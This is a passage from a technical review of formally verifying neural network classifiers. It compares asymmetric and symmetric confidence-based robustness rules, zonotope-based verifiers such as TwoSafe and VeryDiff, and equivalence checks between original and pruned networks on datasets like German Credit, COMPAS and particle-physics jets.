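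With two classes, ties remain possible because the caps at 0.5 can leave a short flat stretch where the two halves of the segmented sigmoid meet. This stretch reaches at most about 0.02 to either side of zero. Suppose y has logits 0.01 and 0. The sigmoid's inputs for the two classes are then 0.01 and −0.01, which can both fall on the flat stretch and give the classes the same score. The query treats y as a member of whichever class it is checking, so it can miss a neighbour that has changed class with a confidence below about 50.5%. With more classes, the ln(n − 1) term prevents ties on this stretch.

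The gap is small and easy to fix. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the query can compare the logits of y directly, which Marabou can do exactly. The query then needs the approximation only for the confidence of x.

### Four small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained one network on each of four public datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and its network was 71% accurate at classifying applicants as good or bad risks. The Adult network was 77% accurate at predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the Law School network was 94% accurate at predicting whether a student will pass the bar exam. COMPAS concerns reoffending and has three classes, and its network was 74% accurate.

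All four networks are tiny, but the two papers report different sizes. The 2024 paper gives a size of up to 50 neurons. The 2026 follow-up, which shares five of its six authors, reports that the earlier evaluation covered networks of at most 15 ReLU neurons, and describes the Law School network as having four inputs and seven hidden neurons. Neither paper explains the difference. According to the 2024 paper, extra neurons or layers did not improve accuracy.

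For German Credit, Marabou found violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust from 0.75 up, in a binary search that took 45 seconds. The proofs held even at the largest tolerances tested, up to ε = 1.0, but the guarantee there may be vacuous. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as they did when Khedr and Shoukry used the same dataset, a tolerance of 1.0 compares every input with every other. The violations at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so it can satisfy the property at ε = 1.0 only if no input ever reaches a confidence above 0.75. The guarantee would then cover only predictions that the network never makes. The paper does not give the input ranges, so this remains a suspicion.

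The other three networks passed at every threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query. For COMPAS, the approximation error means that the soundness theorem does not cover thresholds below 0.682. The result is odd for Adult and Law School because a two-class network never has a confidence below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. Even allowing for the approximation, it exempts only those with a confidence up to about 51%, where the logits differ by 0.04. The property is then close to unconditional robustness, which no useful classifier on a connected domain can satisfy. Either these networks give the same answer to everyone in a given combination of categories, or their two logits stay almost equal within a distance ε of every decision boundary.

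The accuracies fit the first explanation. About 95% of the students in the Law School data passed the bar, and about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always gave the more common answer would be about as accurate as these networks. By comparison, Khedr and Shoukry's ordinary Adult network reached 84.55%. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so we can't confirm the explanation by checking how often each of the 2024 networks predicts each class.

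The fairness results are more varied:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved fair | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved fair | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | violated | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | violated | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | violated | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved fair | 171 min |

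The German Credit proofs are the strongest in the table. With two classes and κ = 0.5, they come close to proving fairness without any confidence condition, and the proven property is not trivially true because this network uses both classes. For COMPAS and gender, the paper reports violations at all confidence values.

Ethnicity in the COMPAS dataset is the hard case. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the violating pair that Marabou found, its confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair at confidence levels above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and that the softmax approximation leaves the range between them undecided. Even on this reading, the network can be 96.9% confident about one person and give a different answer for someone who differs only in ethnicity.

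However, the proof at 0.999 has a problem, because its query should have returned the violation at 0.969. With the paper's error of 0.171 for three classes, certifying 0.999 means running the query at 0.828. An input with a real confidence of 0.969 leaves 3.1% for the other two classes, and however they split it, the approximate confidence is at least 0.93, which is above the query's threshold. If the query ran at a threshold high enough to miss this pair of inputs, adding 0.171 gives a number above 1, and the theorem certifies nothing. The violation stands because it was checked on the real network, but the proof needs to be redone. The margin formula from Teuber and colleagues would suit this, since it is far more precise at such a high threshold.

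The 2024 tool failed on larger networks. Athavale and colleagues reran it in 2026 with a limit of two hours per query and ε = 0.001. It again proved the Law School network robust in about two seconds. On a five-class network with 80 ReLUs, designed to sort particles at CERN, it reported a false violation at κ = 0.9 and ran out of time at 0.99. It also timed out on an aircraft-collision network with 300 ReLUs and ran out of memory on a 500-ReLU network that recognises human activities from sensor readings. The group's newer verifier has proved the same asymmetric rule for all three larger networks at some thresholds, so in those cases the failures were due to the older tool's limits rather than the rule itself.

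## The case for forbidding only confident contradictions

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. At κ = 0.8 this pair violates the asymmetric rule, because the network was confident about the original and the class changed. Athavale and colleagues, who gave this example in June 2026, argue that the rule is often stricter than it needs to be. Many systems reject answers below a chosen confidence or pass them to a person. If that threshold is 80%, the system never acts on the "cat" answer. It would wrongly accept "cat" if the network gave that label with 85% confidence.

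Their alternative, symmetric confidence-based robustness, applies only when the network is confident about both inputs:

for all x and y in the domain: if |x − y| ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(y)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

The asymmetric rule keeps every confident input more than ε away from all inputs of other classes. The symmetric rule requires this distance only between confident inputs of different classes. If we relabel every answer with confidence at or below κ as an abstention, the symmetric rule has the same form as the definition in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which exempts inputs that the network places in an extra "abstain" class.

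### How much weaker the rule is

Any network that satisfies the asymmetric rule also satisfies the symmetric one. Take two inputs x and y within ε of each other, both classified with confidence above κ. The asymmetric rule requires y to have the same class as x because the confidence on x is above κ, so the symmetric rule holds too. For both rules, a proof at one threshold also covers every higher one.

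The same argument gives a stronger result on a box-shaped domain, where an asymmetric proof for a tolerance of ε is also a symmetric proof for 2ε. Suppose x and y are both confident and at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint lies inside the box and within ε of each. The asymmetric rule gives the midpoint the class of x and also the class of y, so the two classes must be equal.

Athavale and colleagues show that the converse fails, using the one-dimensional classifier whose logits are x and 0. Let κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. By the margin formula, this classifier is more than 75% confident only when x is above 1.099 or below −1.099. These two regions are 2.197 apart, so the classifier never confidently puts two inputs within 1.5 of each other in different classes, and the symmetric rule holds. But the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are exactly 1.5 apart. The classifier puts 1.1 in one class with just over 75% confidence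 and −0.4 in the other with 60%, which violates the asymmetric rule.

For this classifier at ε = 1.5, the asymmetric rule first holds at κ = 81.8% and the symmetric rule at 67.9%. The symmetric rule is looser and guarantees less about each answer, but it lets a user trust more of the classifier's answers.

### Where the stricter rule is still needed

The dog-and-cat example starts from the confident photograph, but an attacker can also start from the low-confidence one. Suppose the network classifies an unaltered photograph as "cat" with 60% confidence, so the system would send it to a person. The attacker changes a few pixels, the network classifies the altered photograph as "dog" with 95% confidence, and the system accepts this without review. The symmetric rule permits this because confidence was low on one of the two inputs. Similarly, a bank applicant whose file would have gone to a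 loan officer could adjust a few entries and get an automatic approval. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not prevent this, because the system receives only the altered input, which the network classifies with high confidence. The asymmetric rule helps because it forbids such pairs.

The argument for the looser rule also assumes that someone can deal with the rejected answers. Two of the networks in the 2026 experiments are poorly suited to this, because the particle classifier at CERN works under strict real-time limits and an aircraft on a collision course needs advice immediately. If a system acts on every answer, a low-confidence mistake does as much damage as a confident one. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) makes the related objection that definitions built on an abstain class cannot be used to reason about ordinary classifiers, which lack one. For systems that act on every answer, the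 2024 demand by Athavale and colleagues that confident inputs be "immune to adversarial perturbations" is more useful.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, independently arrived at an asymmetric rule. They measure confidence by the margin between the top class and its nearest rival, and require a confident input to keep its class under a given change, however small the margin becomes. They also offer another way to relax the rule, by specifying which mistakes matter. A designer might accept that a small change turns a dog into a cat, but not into a truck. This relaxation doesn't require a person to review unsure answers.

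Rejecting an input can cause problems even when a person is available to handle it. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to adjust the speed. They also tested CCAT, an earlier method that trains a classifier to reject altered images. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered test images, but suitable changes in pixel brightness of at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it reject 99.30% of them. An attacker could use such changes to flood human reviewers with rejected images.

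The asymmetric rule does not avoid this last problem, though. It fixes the class of y but not its confidence, so a small change may still push a confident answer below κ and trigger a rejection. To prevent this, a designer would need a separate property that limits how far the confidence can fall, like the one Afzal and colleagues proposed for the picture of the ship.

### Enclosing a network's values in a zonotope

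The 2026 paper also introduces a faster way to prove both rules. The method encloses the values that a network can produce in a zonotope, which is described by a centre plus a fixed set of vectors called generators, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. For example, if a is such a variable, 0.5 + 0.5a describes the interval from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and one generator of length 0.5.

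Zonotopes record which values depend on the same variable. Let the toy network's inputs be x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, so that both range from 0 to 1. The sum entering the first hidden neuron is 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which ranges from 0 to 2, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The sum entering the second is 0.5a − 0.5b, which ranges from −1 to 1. ReLU sets its negative values to 0, and no zonotope can describe the result exactly.

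The method encloses the bent part in a slanted band. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. A new variable v, also between −1 and 1, covers the width of the band:

z₂ = 0.25 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.25v

Adding the two neurons gives 1.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25v, which is at most 2.5. The true maximum is 2, and bounding the neurons separately gave 3. The zonotope gives a tighter bound than separate bounding because b raises one neuron while lowering the other, so the two effects partly cancel in the sum. Athavale and colleagues work through the same example with an error term twice as large, which is still sound but raises the bound to 3.

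Comparing two runs adds a difficulty because each run has its own error variables. Suppose both runs of the toy network receive the same input. The second neuron must then have the same value in both, but subtracting one zonotope from the other leaves 0.25v − 0.25w, where w is the other run's error variable. This allows a difference of up to 0.5. In their work on comparing two different networks, Teuber and colleagues avoid this by propagating a third zonotope that encloses the difference. In this example, that zonotope starts at zero and stays at zero through every layer.

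### Encoding two nearby inputs

For global robustness, the two runs use the same network but different inputs, so the difference no longer starts at zero. Athavale and colleagues needed a starting description that covers exactly the allowed pairs of inputs. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a pair is allowed if x and y are both in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues explain why the obvious encodings fail, then give their own.

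Suppose the two inputs share a generator, so that x and y both equal 0.5 + 0.5s, and we describe their difference separately as 0.1t. The difference seems to have the right range, but the formulas for x and y make them equal. This encoding is unsound because the analysis would omit pairs such as 0 and 0.1, so we could conclude that a network is robust when it is not.

Giving each input its own generator keeps the analysis sound but makes it imprecise. With x = 0.5 + 0.5s and y = 0.5 + 0.5t, the difference is 0.5s − 0.5t, which can be as large as 1, ten times the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier could impose the tolerance at the end, but by then the loose bounds have passed through every layer.

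We could instead set the difference to 0.1u, where u is a new generator. This gives the correct range but loses the connection between the difference and the inputs. The connection matters because the ReLU rules combine the difference with the inputs in expressions such as (x − y) − 0.5x. With independent generators, the bounds on this expression are −0.6 and 0.1, while its true range is −0.55 to 0.05.

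Another option is to define y as x plus a small movement, so that x = 0.5 + 0.5s and y = 0.5 + 0.5s + 0.1t. The difference is now right, but y ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier would have to prove robustness for inputs that cannot occur and might report a violation at y = −0.1. Shrinking the shared generator to 0.4 would keep y inside the domain, but x would then range only from 0.1 to 0.9, making the encoding unsound again.

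The solution is to split the tolerance between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t

y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05u

x − y = 0.05t − 0.05u

Athavale and colleagues call s the primary generator and t and u the secondary ones. The primary generator sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95 that both inputs share, and each input can move independently up to 0.05 away from it. The reachable points form a halo around the shared one, hence the paper's name for these sets, differential halo zonotopes. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but the two never differ by more than 0.1. The bounds on (x − y) − 0.5x are now −0.55 and 0.05, which is the true range.

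We still have to check that no allowed pair is missing. The midpoint of two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 is within 0.05 of both, so it can serve as the shared point. If the midpoint is below 0.05, we use 0.05 instead. Both inputs must then be between 0 and 0.1, so they are within 0.05 of that point. The same reasoning works at the upper end. Athavale and colleagues proved the general version in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

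With several inputs, each gets its own three generators. A network with 561 inputs therefore starts with 1,683.

### From the first layer to a verdict

The verifier pushes three zonotopes through the network together, one for each run and one for the difference between them. When a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the constant cancels out of the difference, and the weights multiply it. ReLU is harder to handle because a neuron may be always on, always off or undecided in each run, which makes nine combinations. The method of Teuber and colleagues adds a new error term to the difference in only three of them, where the neuron is undecided in both runs, or undecided in one and always on in the other.

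When a neuron is undecided in both runs, the method uses the fact that ReLU keeps the new difference between zero and the old one. If both inputs of the toy network may change by 0.1, the sums entering the second neuron differ by at most 0.2, and the difference zonotope keeps this limit after ReLU. Subtracting the zonotopes of the two runs would give a limit of 0.6.

At the output, the verifier has to decide whether the three zonotopes leave room for a violation. For every choice of two different classes j and k, it sets up a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints:

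- in the run on x, the logit of class j exceeds every other logit by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ))
- in the run on y, the logit of class k exceeds every other logit by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ))
- the logits of the two runs differ by an amount that matches the difference zonotope

The unknowns are the generator variables, each between −1 and 1. Each ordered pair of classes may need its own program, so a network with five classes needs up to 20 and one with six needs up to 30. If no program has a solution, the network obeys the rule on this set of inputs. If one does, the verifier runs the real network on the corresponding inputs and reports a violation only if the network breaks the rule there. Otherwise it splits the problem and tries again.

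The same procedure checks the asymmetric rule if we replace the margin in the constraint on y with zero. The symmetric rule is easier to prove because violating it requires a larger change in the lead of class j over class k. At κ = 0.9, that lead has to drop from at least 2.197 to zero to violate the asymmetric rule. To violate the symmetric rule, k must also gain a lead of 2.197 over j, so the total change is at least 4.394, which the verifier can rule out with much looser bounds on the difference.

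### Splitting without losing pairs

Splitting the input range in half, the usual way to tighten a verifier's bounds, is unsafe when the property compares two inputs. If we split the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and require both inputs to lie in the same half, we never compare 0.45 with 0.52, so a network that changes class at 0.5 with high confidence on both sides would wrongly pass verification.

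Athavale and colleagues split a generator instead. The shared point lies between 0.05 and 0.5 when s is negative, and between 0.5 and 0.95 when s is positive. Each input can still differ from the shared point by up to 0.05, so one part covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. For example, the pair 0.45 and 0.52 has its midpoint at 0.485, so it falls in the lower part. Some work is repeated where the parts overlap, but every allowed pair falls in at least one of them.

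The verifier can also split the secondary generators, which narrows how far each input can deviate from the shared point. It estimates which generator most influences the output bounds and splits that one. Primary generators are usually much longer than secondary ones, so the verifier rescales the estimates before comparing them.

### TwoSafe on four networks

Athavale and colleagues built the method into a tool called TwoSafe and tested it with a limit of two hours per query. The networks were:

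- Law, the small network from the 2024 experiments, with 4 inputs, 7 ReLUs and 2 classes
- LHC, the particle classifier, with 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs and 5 classes
- ACAS Xu, one of the aircraft networks, with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and 5 classes, tested on a restricted box of inputs
- HAR, the activity recogniser, with 561 inputs, 500 ReLUs and 6 classes

| Network | ε | κ | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
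|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | **proved, 58 s** |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | **proved, 6,914 s** |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
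| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proved, 1.4 to 2.4 s | proved, 6 to 12 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | **proved, 11 s** |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s |

Athavale and colleagues extended the older Marabou-based tool to the symmetric rule, but it again produced a proof only for the Law network. Across both rules, it reported ten violations for LHC and ACAS Xu, all spurious.

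A large input space did not by itself make a network hard for TwoSafe. HAR has by far the most inputs, yet TwoSafe proved every HAR result in the table without splitting. The HAR network's developers trained it with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes many weights to zero and tends to make verification easier. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, but approximation errors build up across its six layers. Its symmetric proof took 2,838 splits at κ = 0.99 and 168,798 at κ = 0.6.

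Many of the symmetric results add nothing new, because they follow from an asymmetric proof in the same row. Some also took longer to prove. For LHC at κ = 0.9, TwoSafe needed 38 seconds for the weaker, symmetric rule and 0.7 seconds for the stronger, asymmetric one. Somebody who needs only the symmetric guarantee may therefore save time by trying the asymmetric proof first, at least briefly.

The three results in bold are the ones where TwoSafe proved the symmetric rule but not the asymmetric one. In each case the looser, symmetric rule lowered the provable threshold by one step of the table, for instance from 0.9 to 0.8 for LHC. We would expect about this much from the doubled margin. To prove the asymmetric rule for HAR at κ = 0.99, the verifier has to rule out a change of 4.60 in the lead of one class over another. This is nearly the same task as proving the symmetric rule at κ = 0.9,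 where the change is 4.39. For ACAS Xu, the corresponding figures are 0.85 for the asymmetric rule at κ = 0.7 and 0.81 for the symmetric rule at κ = 0.6.

The HAR result is the most useful of the three. An ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range, and the proof covers shifts of that size in all 561 readings at once. Under any such shift, an answer with more than 90% confidence cannot change to a different answer with more than 90% confidence. The corresponding asymmetric proof requires 99% confidence, so it does not cover answers between 90% and 99%.

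### Unproved is not the same as false

A timeout shows only that TwoSafe did not finish. It found no input that violates the asymmetric rule in any of the three cases in bold, so that rule may hold there too. For ACAS Xu, the symmetric proof finished less than five minutes before the limit, and a longer limit might have been enough for the asymmetric one. Athavale and colleagues write that the asymmetric rule "may fail to hold even for intuitively secure DNNs", but they concede that their inconclusive results may be due to the verifier. The one-dimensional classifier is their only confirmed example of a network that satisfies the symmetric rule and breaks the asymmetric one at the same settings.

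The table also understates the results for HAR. At ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, TwoSafe found two neighbouring inputs that the network puts in different classes with more than 60% confidence each. This pair also violates the asymmetric rule, since the class changes and at least one input is confident. The table lists the asymmetric query as out of memory, and the paper calls it inconclusive, but the counterexample in the next column shows that the network violates the rule. At ε = 0.001 the network satisfies both rules.

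We can estimate how steep a network would have to be to break the asymmetric rule in the three open cases. For LHC at κ = 0.8, the lead of one class over another must fall by at least 1.386 while each of the 16 inputs changes by no more than 0.001. So at some point between the two inputs, the lead must change at a rate of at least 87 per unit of input, averaged over all the inputs. For ACAS Xu at κ = 0.6, the rate is 81. For HAR at κ = 0.9, it is only 0.4, because the effects of changing its 561 inputs can add up. A real violation is therefore easier to imagine for HAR than for LHC or ACAS Xu, though the paper does not report how steep any of these networks is.

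An active search for counterexamples could settle some of these cases, but TwoSafe tests only the candidates that its linear programs produce. VeryDiff, the tool TwoSafe builds on, has the same weakness. When Teuber and colleagues used VeryDiff to compare pairs of digit-recognising networks, it found 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, which attacks networks directly, found 110. Athavale and colleagues list a better search as future work.

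## The case for agreement with another model

Both robustness rules compare one network's outputs on two neighbouring inputs. A rule can also compare two networks on the same input, which is useful when engineers change a network they have already tested. They may prune it (remove neurons or weights), quantise it (store its numbers with less precision) or retrain it. A particle classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), for example, must be very small to meet its time limits.

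Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that measuring a compressed network's accuracy can miss particular inputs on which it does much worse than the original. If people trust the original network, they can use it as the specification and require the new one to give the same answers, so nobody has to define a class such as "cat". Teuber and colleagues make this case for classifiers. They also see less danger in relying on confidence here, because it comes from a network that people already trust.

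### Three kinds of equivalence

Let f be the reference network and g the new one. For every input x in the domain, three properties in this literature require:

- ε-equivalence: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε
- Top-1 equivalence: class(f(x)) = class(g(x))
- confidence-based equivalence: if conf(f(x)) ≥ κ, then class(f(x)) = class(g(x))

In ε-equivalence, ε limits the difference between the two networks' outputs, not between inputs. Two ε-equivalent networks can still predict different classes. If the reference network gives two classes the logits 0.01 and 0, and the new network gives them 0 and 0.01, each logit differs by only 0.01, but the prediction changes. Conversely, a network that doubles every logit of the reference always predicts the same class, but its logits can be far from the original ones. Teuber and colleagues found digit-recognising networks for which a verifier gave different results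 for ε-equivalence and for agreement on the predicted class.

Users of a classifier usually want top-1 equivalence, but on a large domain it almost always fails after pruning. For example, the one-dimensional classifier with logits x and 0 changes class at zero. If pruning turns the first logit into x + 0.05, the boundary moves to −0.05, and the two networks assign different classes to inputs between −0.05 and 0. Top-1 equivalence requires the two boundaries to coincide across the whole domain. That can happen if the engineers remove only neurons that never affect the output, but any other pruning is likely to shift the boundary somewhere.

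Teuber and colleagues introduced confidence-based equivalence, which tolerates such shifts. In the example, the reference network's confidence is at most 51.2% wherever the two networks disagree, so the property holds at κ = 0.52.

The condition uses the reference's confidence, which a device that runs only the compressed network cannot compute. A user who sees a 95% confident answer from the new network therefore doesn't know whether the guarantee covers that input. Swapping f and g in the definition would solve this, since the reference would then have to agree wherever the new network is confident. But the new network could then be unsure, and wrong, about inputs that the reference classifies with high confidence.

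### Tracking the difference between two networks

A product network can also join two different networks, but separate errors in the two halves again pile up. In 2020, Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential verification, which tracks the difference layer by layer, in two tools, ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff. Suppose a neuron receives u in the reference and v in the new network, with weights w and w′ and constants b and b′. The difference between the results is

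(wu + b) − (w′v + b′) = w(u − v) + (w − w′)v + (b − b′)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference this layer introduces. Suppose both networks receive the same value v between 0 and 10, with weights of 1 and 0.98 and no constants. Their outputs then differ by 0.02v, which is at most 0.2. Bounding each network's output separately would allow a difference of up to 10.

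ReluDiff and NeuroDiff use bounds that are linear functions of the input and check only ε-equivalence. Teuber and colleagues' VeryDiff uses zonotopes and can also check whether two networks predict the same class. Li and colleagues say existing differential verifiers cannot handle pruned networks, whose layers no longer match the original network's in size, and they fill the gaps with dummy neurons that always output zero. But VeryDiff already handled pruned networks, and Teuber and colleagues describe similar padding with rows of zeros.

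Tracking the difference helps greatly with ε-equivalence. In one test, Teuber and colleagues compared a digit recogniser with a copy that had lost 5% of its neurons. The test had 701 queries, each about whether the two networks' outputs stayed within 1.0 of each other on a region around an image. VeryDiff proved 352 of them with difference tracking and 23 without it, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. NeuroDiff's software checks only one output, so the researchers compared it with VeryDiff separately on that easier property. In that comparison, VeryDiff proved 457 queries about digit recognisers and NeuroDiff proved 410.

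### Why small differences do not settle the class

Tight bounds on the difference between two networks' logits rarely help to prove Top-1 equivalence. Suppose the verifier has proved that no logit differs by more than d between the two networks, and the reference network predicts class A with a lead of m over the runner-up, class B. In the new network, A's logit may be as much as d lower and B's as much as d higher, which guarantees A a lead of only m − 2d. The bound therefore guarantees the same prediction only if m is greater than 2d.

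Top-1 equivalence covers inputs right next to the decision boundary, where m is close to zero, so any positive d leaves some of them unprotected. A confidence condition removes those inputs. By the margin formula, every input it covers has a lead of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), and half of that lead is available for d:

| Condition on the reference | Guaranteed lead | Class is safe if d is below |
|---|---|---|
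| None (Top-1 equivalence) | 0 | no positive d is small enough |
| κ = 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.20 |
| κ = 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.10 |
| κ = 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.30 |
| κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.118 | 8.06 |

VeryDiff can sometimes succeed with a larger d, because its linear programs account for how changes in different logits depend on each other. But the problem at the boundary remains, because a change that increases A's lead over B reduces B's lead over A. This makes inputs on A's side less likely to change class and inputs on B's side more likely to. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification in general, whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds.

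Their experiments support this. On small regions around digit images, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence for 1,401 queries with difference tracking and 1,433 without it. The extra bounds contributed little, and the time used to compute them would have been better spent splitting the regions further. The high totals show that Top-1 equivalence is often provable on small regions, where the reference may predict only one class and so have no decision boundary.

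The calculation also links the two provable properties. If two networks' logits never differ by more than 1.0, a class that leads by more than 2 in one network also ranks first in the other. A lead of 2 corresponds to κ = 0.881. An ε-equivalence proof at 1.0, like those for the digit recognisers, therefore proves confidence-based equivalence on the same region for every threshold above 0.881.

### VeryDiff on particle-physics networks

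To test confidence-based equivalence on larger regions, Teuber and colleagues trained four small networks to sort particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into five classes. Three had two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons each, and the fourth had four layers of 20. The researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons and trained each pruned network a little more, which gave 40 new networks to compare with their originals. The regions were boxes extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations around the average of each of the 16 inputs. With eight confidence thresholds from κ = 0.5 to κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, there were 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

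VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 queries, proved 77 and left 96 undecided. α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5, though this median covers at most 18 queries. The researchers also ran every tool on a single processor thread, which disadvantages α,β-CROWN because it is designed to use graphics processors.

Difference tracking explains little of the gap between 77 and 18, since VeryDiff proved 73 queries even without it. Difference tracking mainly made VeryDiff faster, by a factor of up to 677 at κ = 0.99, and added a few proofs at lower thresholds. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved equivalence at κ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the box when the ten minutes ran out, despite splitting the box into about four times as many pieces.

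Some of the proofs guarantee very little. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for 10 of the 40 networks, and VeryDiff matched or beat its threshold on all ten. On three of them, the thresholds matched because neither tool proved anything below κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. Those three guarantees cover only inputs on which the reference network is at least 99.99999% confident, which means its top logit exceeds every other by at least about 16. The paper doesn't report how many inputs reach that level, so these guarantees may be vacuous.

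The refutations are more informative. Pruning cut the accuracy of 17 of the 40 networks from about 75% to 57% or less, so a verifier should refute equivalence for them. The other 23 kept their accuracy within about one percentage point of their originals. Even if VeryDiff refuted all 680 queries about those 17 networks, it must also have refuted at least 747 of the 920 queries about the other 23. Nearly unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a pruned network still agrees with its original, even where the original was confident. However, some counterexamples may be unrealistic, because a box that lets 16 measurements vary independently includes combinations that no collision would produce.

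Results were better on an easier task, distinguishing two varieties of rice using seven measurements. The original networks were about 93% accurate. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries about networks that the researchers had only pruned, and 347 of 1,152 about networks they had also retrained.

### Allowing a few disagreements

A counterexample doesn't show how common disagreement is. Li and colleagues therefore argue for abandoning worst-case equivalence for compressed networks, since one rare input can disqualify an efficient network. They propose requiring |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε on at least a share γ of the domain, such as 99.99%. Their tool, SimCert, first bounds the difference between the networks from above and below with linear functions of the input, as other differential verifiers do. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, to limit how often those bounds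 can exceed ε. The inequality accounts for how widely a quantity varies, so it gives tighter limits when the two networks usually stay close.

The gains over worst-case verification are modest. Li and colleagues pruned an image classifier by 1% to 15% and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary around a reference image. Accepting a failure rate of 0.01% extended the provable range of variation by 9% to 20%. The probability bounds can also be very loose. In the paper's one-dimensional example, SimCert guarantees that the outputs stay close on at least 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method. Calculating the share directly from the same two lines gives 77.8%.

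This relaxation by Li and colleagues allows a confident contradiction if it is rare enough, while the confidence condition of Teuber and colleagues allows any number of disagreements on inputs where the reference is unsure. The confidence condition seems the better choice for a safety-critical classifier, because the share γ treats all parts of the region alike and does not identify which inputs fail.

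### What the reference cannot guarantee

A network proven equivalent to a reference network can share the reference's errors. The original particle networks were wrong on about a quarter of their test examples. If one of them makes a mistake with 95% confidence, a new network that is equivalent at κ = 0.9 has to make the same mistake. This is a particular problem for retraining, because engineers often retrain a network to correct its errors, and the verifier would report each corrected confident error as a violation.

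The new network inherits only part of the reference's robustness. Suppose the reference satisfies the symmetric rule and the new network is equivalent to it at the same κ. If the reference is confident on two neighbouring inputs, both networks give those inputs the same class. The asymmetric rule does not carry over in the same way, because the new network may predict any class on neighbours where the reference is not confident.

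Differential verification also helped less in the rice experiments as the difference between the networks' weights grew. Difference tracking made proofs more than 100 times faster at the median when the weights differed by less than 20 in total. It helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two, perhaps because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone planning to verify equivalence make networks wider instead of deeper.

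*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) considers much larger models and compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. This can reveal a programming error introduced when engineers move a model from one framework to another, but it does not show whether a pruned or retrained model still gives the same answers.

### Agreement among independently trained networks

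So far, the second network has been a modified copy of the first, but agreement might mean more if the two had been trained separately. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the "Karenina hypothesis", named after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. It holds that there are many ways to be wrong but correct answers tend to be similar, so if several networks trained from different random starting points agree on unfamiliar inputs, they are probably right. Agreement is then evidence that a network generalises, meaning that it works on inputs unlike its training examples, and no network has to be trusted in advance.

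The pairwise disagreement threshold is the largest distance between two networks' outputs anywhere in the domain. In the simplest case, it is the smallest ε for which the two networks are ε-equivalent. Marabou finds it by binary search on a product network with a shared input. A network's disagreement score is its average threshold against all the others. The method removes the 25% of networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

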